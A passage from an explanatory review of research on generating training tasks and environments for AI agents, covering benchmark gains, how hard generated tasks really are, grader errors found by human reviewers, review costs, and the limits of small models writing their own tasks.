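Results on a project's own generated tasks can differ greatly from results on outside tests. Shen and colleagues' model improved from 0.204 to 0.815 on their own environments, but gained only 2.8 points on the outside tool-use benchmark. It did better in a year-long online shop simulation, ending with 3.4 times as much money as it did before training, but that task resembles the stock-control problems it had practised. Noronha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 generated tasks and report only that its reward rose during training, so without an outside test we can't tell whether it learned anything useful.

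Faults in human-made benchmarks matter less for these models than for frontier models. A model that goes from 26% to 41% on SWE-bench Verified is still far below the highest score that the benchmark's broken tasks allow. The airline part of τ-bench is more of a problem, because Zhu and colleagues had shown that an agent that does nothing can score 38% on it. Cai and colleagues' model rose from 48% to 56.5% on that part.

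Several of these projects use the same public benchmarks, so a few hundred carefully checked tasks can serve many pipelines at almost no cost to the pipelines' operators.

### Hard tasks and vague ones

Noronha and colleagues argue that when a model writes a task in one go, the difficulty is "largely cosmetic": the wording is convoluted, but a model of similar ability can solve the task easily. As evidence, they tested Claude Opus 4.6 on office tasks from several sources, and called a task easy if its average score was at least 0.8 and hard if it was below 0.3.

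| Source of tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model, an earlier generator | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| AutoGym, easier settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The earlier generator's tasks were too easy to teach Opus much. But that system also works in several stages, so the comparison doesn't test tasks written in one go. AutoGym's harder settings use more complex tasks, more misleading records and vaguer questions. Noronha and colleagues changed all three together, so some of the extra difficulty may come from questions that nobody could interpret with confidence, which would make it cosmetic too.

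Their repair process shows how often a task's apparent difficulty came from a fault. Before repairs, about 200 of the 350 tasks on the harder settings (57%) were hard. After three rounds of repairs and removals, 280 tasks remained, and the number of hard tasks had fallen by nearly half, to about 109. By comparison, more than a third of Terminal-Bench's unsolved tasks lacked the evidence to count as hard.

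Seventy percent of the repaired tasks were hard for gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model, compared with 39% for Opus. Noronha and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the tasks measure real ability. That is a fair conclusion about tasks that Opus solves and the weaker model doesn't, but not about the 39% that Opus usually fails, where broken tasks would be concentrated.

### What people found when they checked

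Chae and colleagues had four graduate students examine a sample of 30 instances of their copied websites and tasks. The students judged that an agent could carry out 90% of the tasks, but that only 76% of the graders correctly detected whether it had succeeded. With such a small sample, the true share of correct graders could be from about 60% to 90%.

The model still improved, probably because of how these graders fail. The most common cause of failure was that resetting a website filled its database with different random data, which made the expected answer out of date. A grader with an outdated answer mostly rejects correct answers. Chae and colleagues trained only on attempts that passed, so a wrongly rejected attempt wasted some computing power but taught the model nothing false. They say that rerunning the program that produced the expected answer reliably finds and fixes these errors.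 Graders that accept wrong answers would do more harm, and the students' figures don't separate the two kinds of error.

In Noronha and colleagues' own tests, people reviewed 300 tasks from the earlier generator and kept 217, rejecting 28%. Human inspectors also checked every AutoGym task in the final sets to confirm that an agent could reach the answer and that the grader matched the question.

Even so, a sample task in the paper's appendix seems to contain an error. It asks which elementary schools miss an 85% target for finishing evaluations on time, and by how much. The data list one school's on-time rate as 84.6%, with 20 of 24 evaluations on time, but 20 out of 24 is 83.3%. The grader accepts answers within 0.5 percentage points of a 0.4-point shortfall, so an agent that checked the arithmetic would report 1.7 points and be marked wrong. This could be a misprint in the paper. If it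 isn't, the error remained despite a blueprint, an automatic repair process and a human inspector.

AutoGym's advertised cost of $2 to $8 per task excludes the inspectors' work, which Noronha and colleagues describe as a one-time study. Half an hour of review at $75 an hour would add $37.50, at least four times the cost of generating the task. Noronha and colleagues estimate that an expert-written task costs $500 to $1,000, in line with what vendors charge, so generation with human review would still be much cheaper. Most of the remaining human labour would go into checking tasks, and very little into writing them.

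### Narrow tasks and small models

These pipelines work best where a database or a calculation supplies the answer. That covers customer service, data analysis and many routine office questions, but not most of the professional work in GDPval. Noronha and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a language model to judge open-ended answers. Copying failed for 39 of the 136 websites that Chae and colleagues analysed, and sites built around video or documents are especially hard to reproduce.

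The tasks are also short. AutoGym's office tasks allow at most 15 tool calls, whereas one MirrorCode attempt ran for 19 days. Shen and colleagues found that their gains held up when they made the simulated businesses larger and ran them for longer, but these tasks are still well short of a month of professional work.

The models trained on these tasks were small by current standards, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Most were also trained with help from a stronger model, which a leading lab doesn't have when training its best system. For example, GPT-5.2 built the websites used to train 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model built the tasks for Cai and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model.

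Liu and colleagues tested training without that help by having each model write its own questions and answers over the same databases, using three published methods. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 5 to 6 points on average. The 9-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points with one method and got slightly or clearly worse with the other two. The random tasks, whose answers came from running the database, improved both models by more than 9 points. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that a model can't simply write and grade its own training tasks. Shen and colleagues' results also suggest this, since a 35-billion-parameter model could build valid environments for itself when ordinary software had already solved the underlying problem.

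Some evidence also suggests that a model can write tasks that a stronger model fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated AutoGym's tasks, and Opus 4.6 failed more often than not on 39% of those at the harder settings. Labs could use such tasks to keep training frontier models, if the tasks are sound. Noronha and colleagues relied on human inspectors to check that they are.
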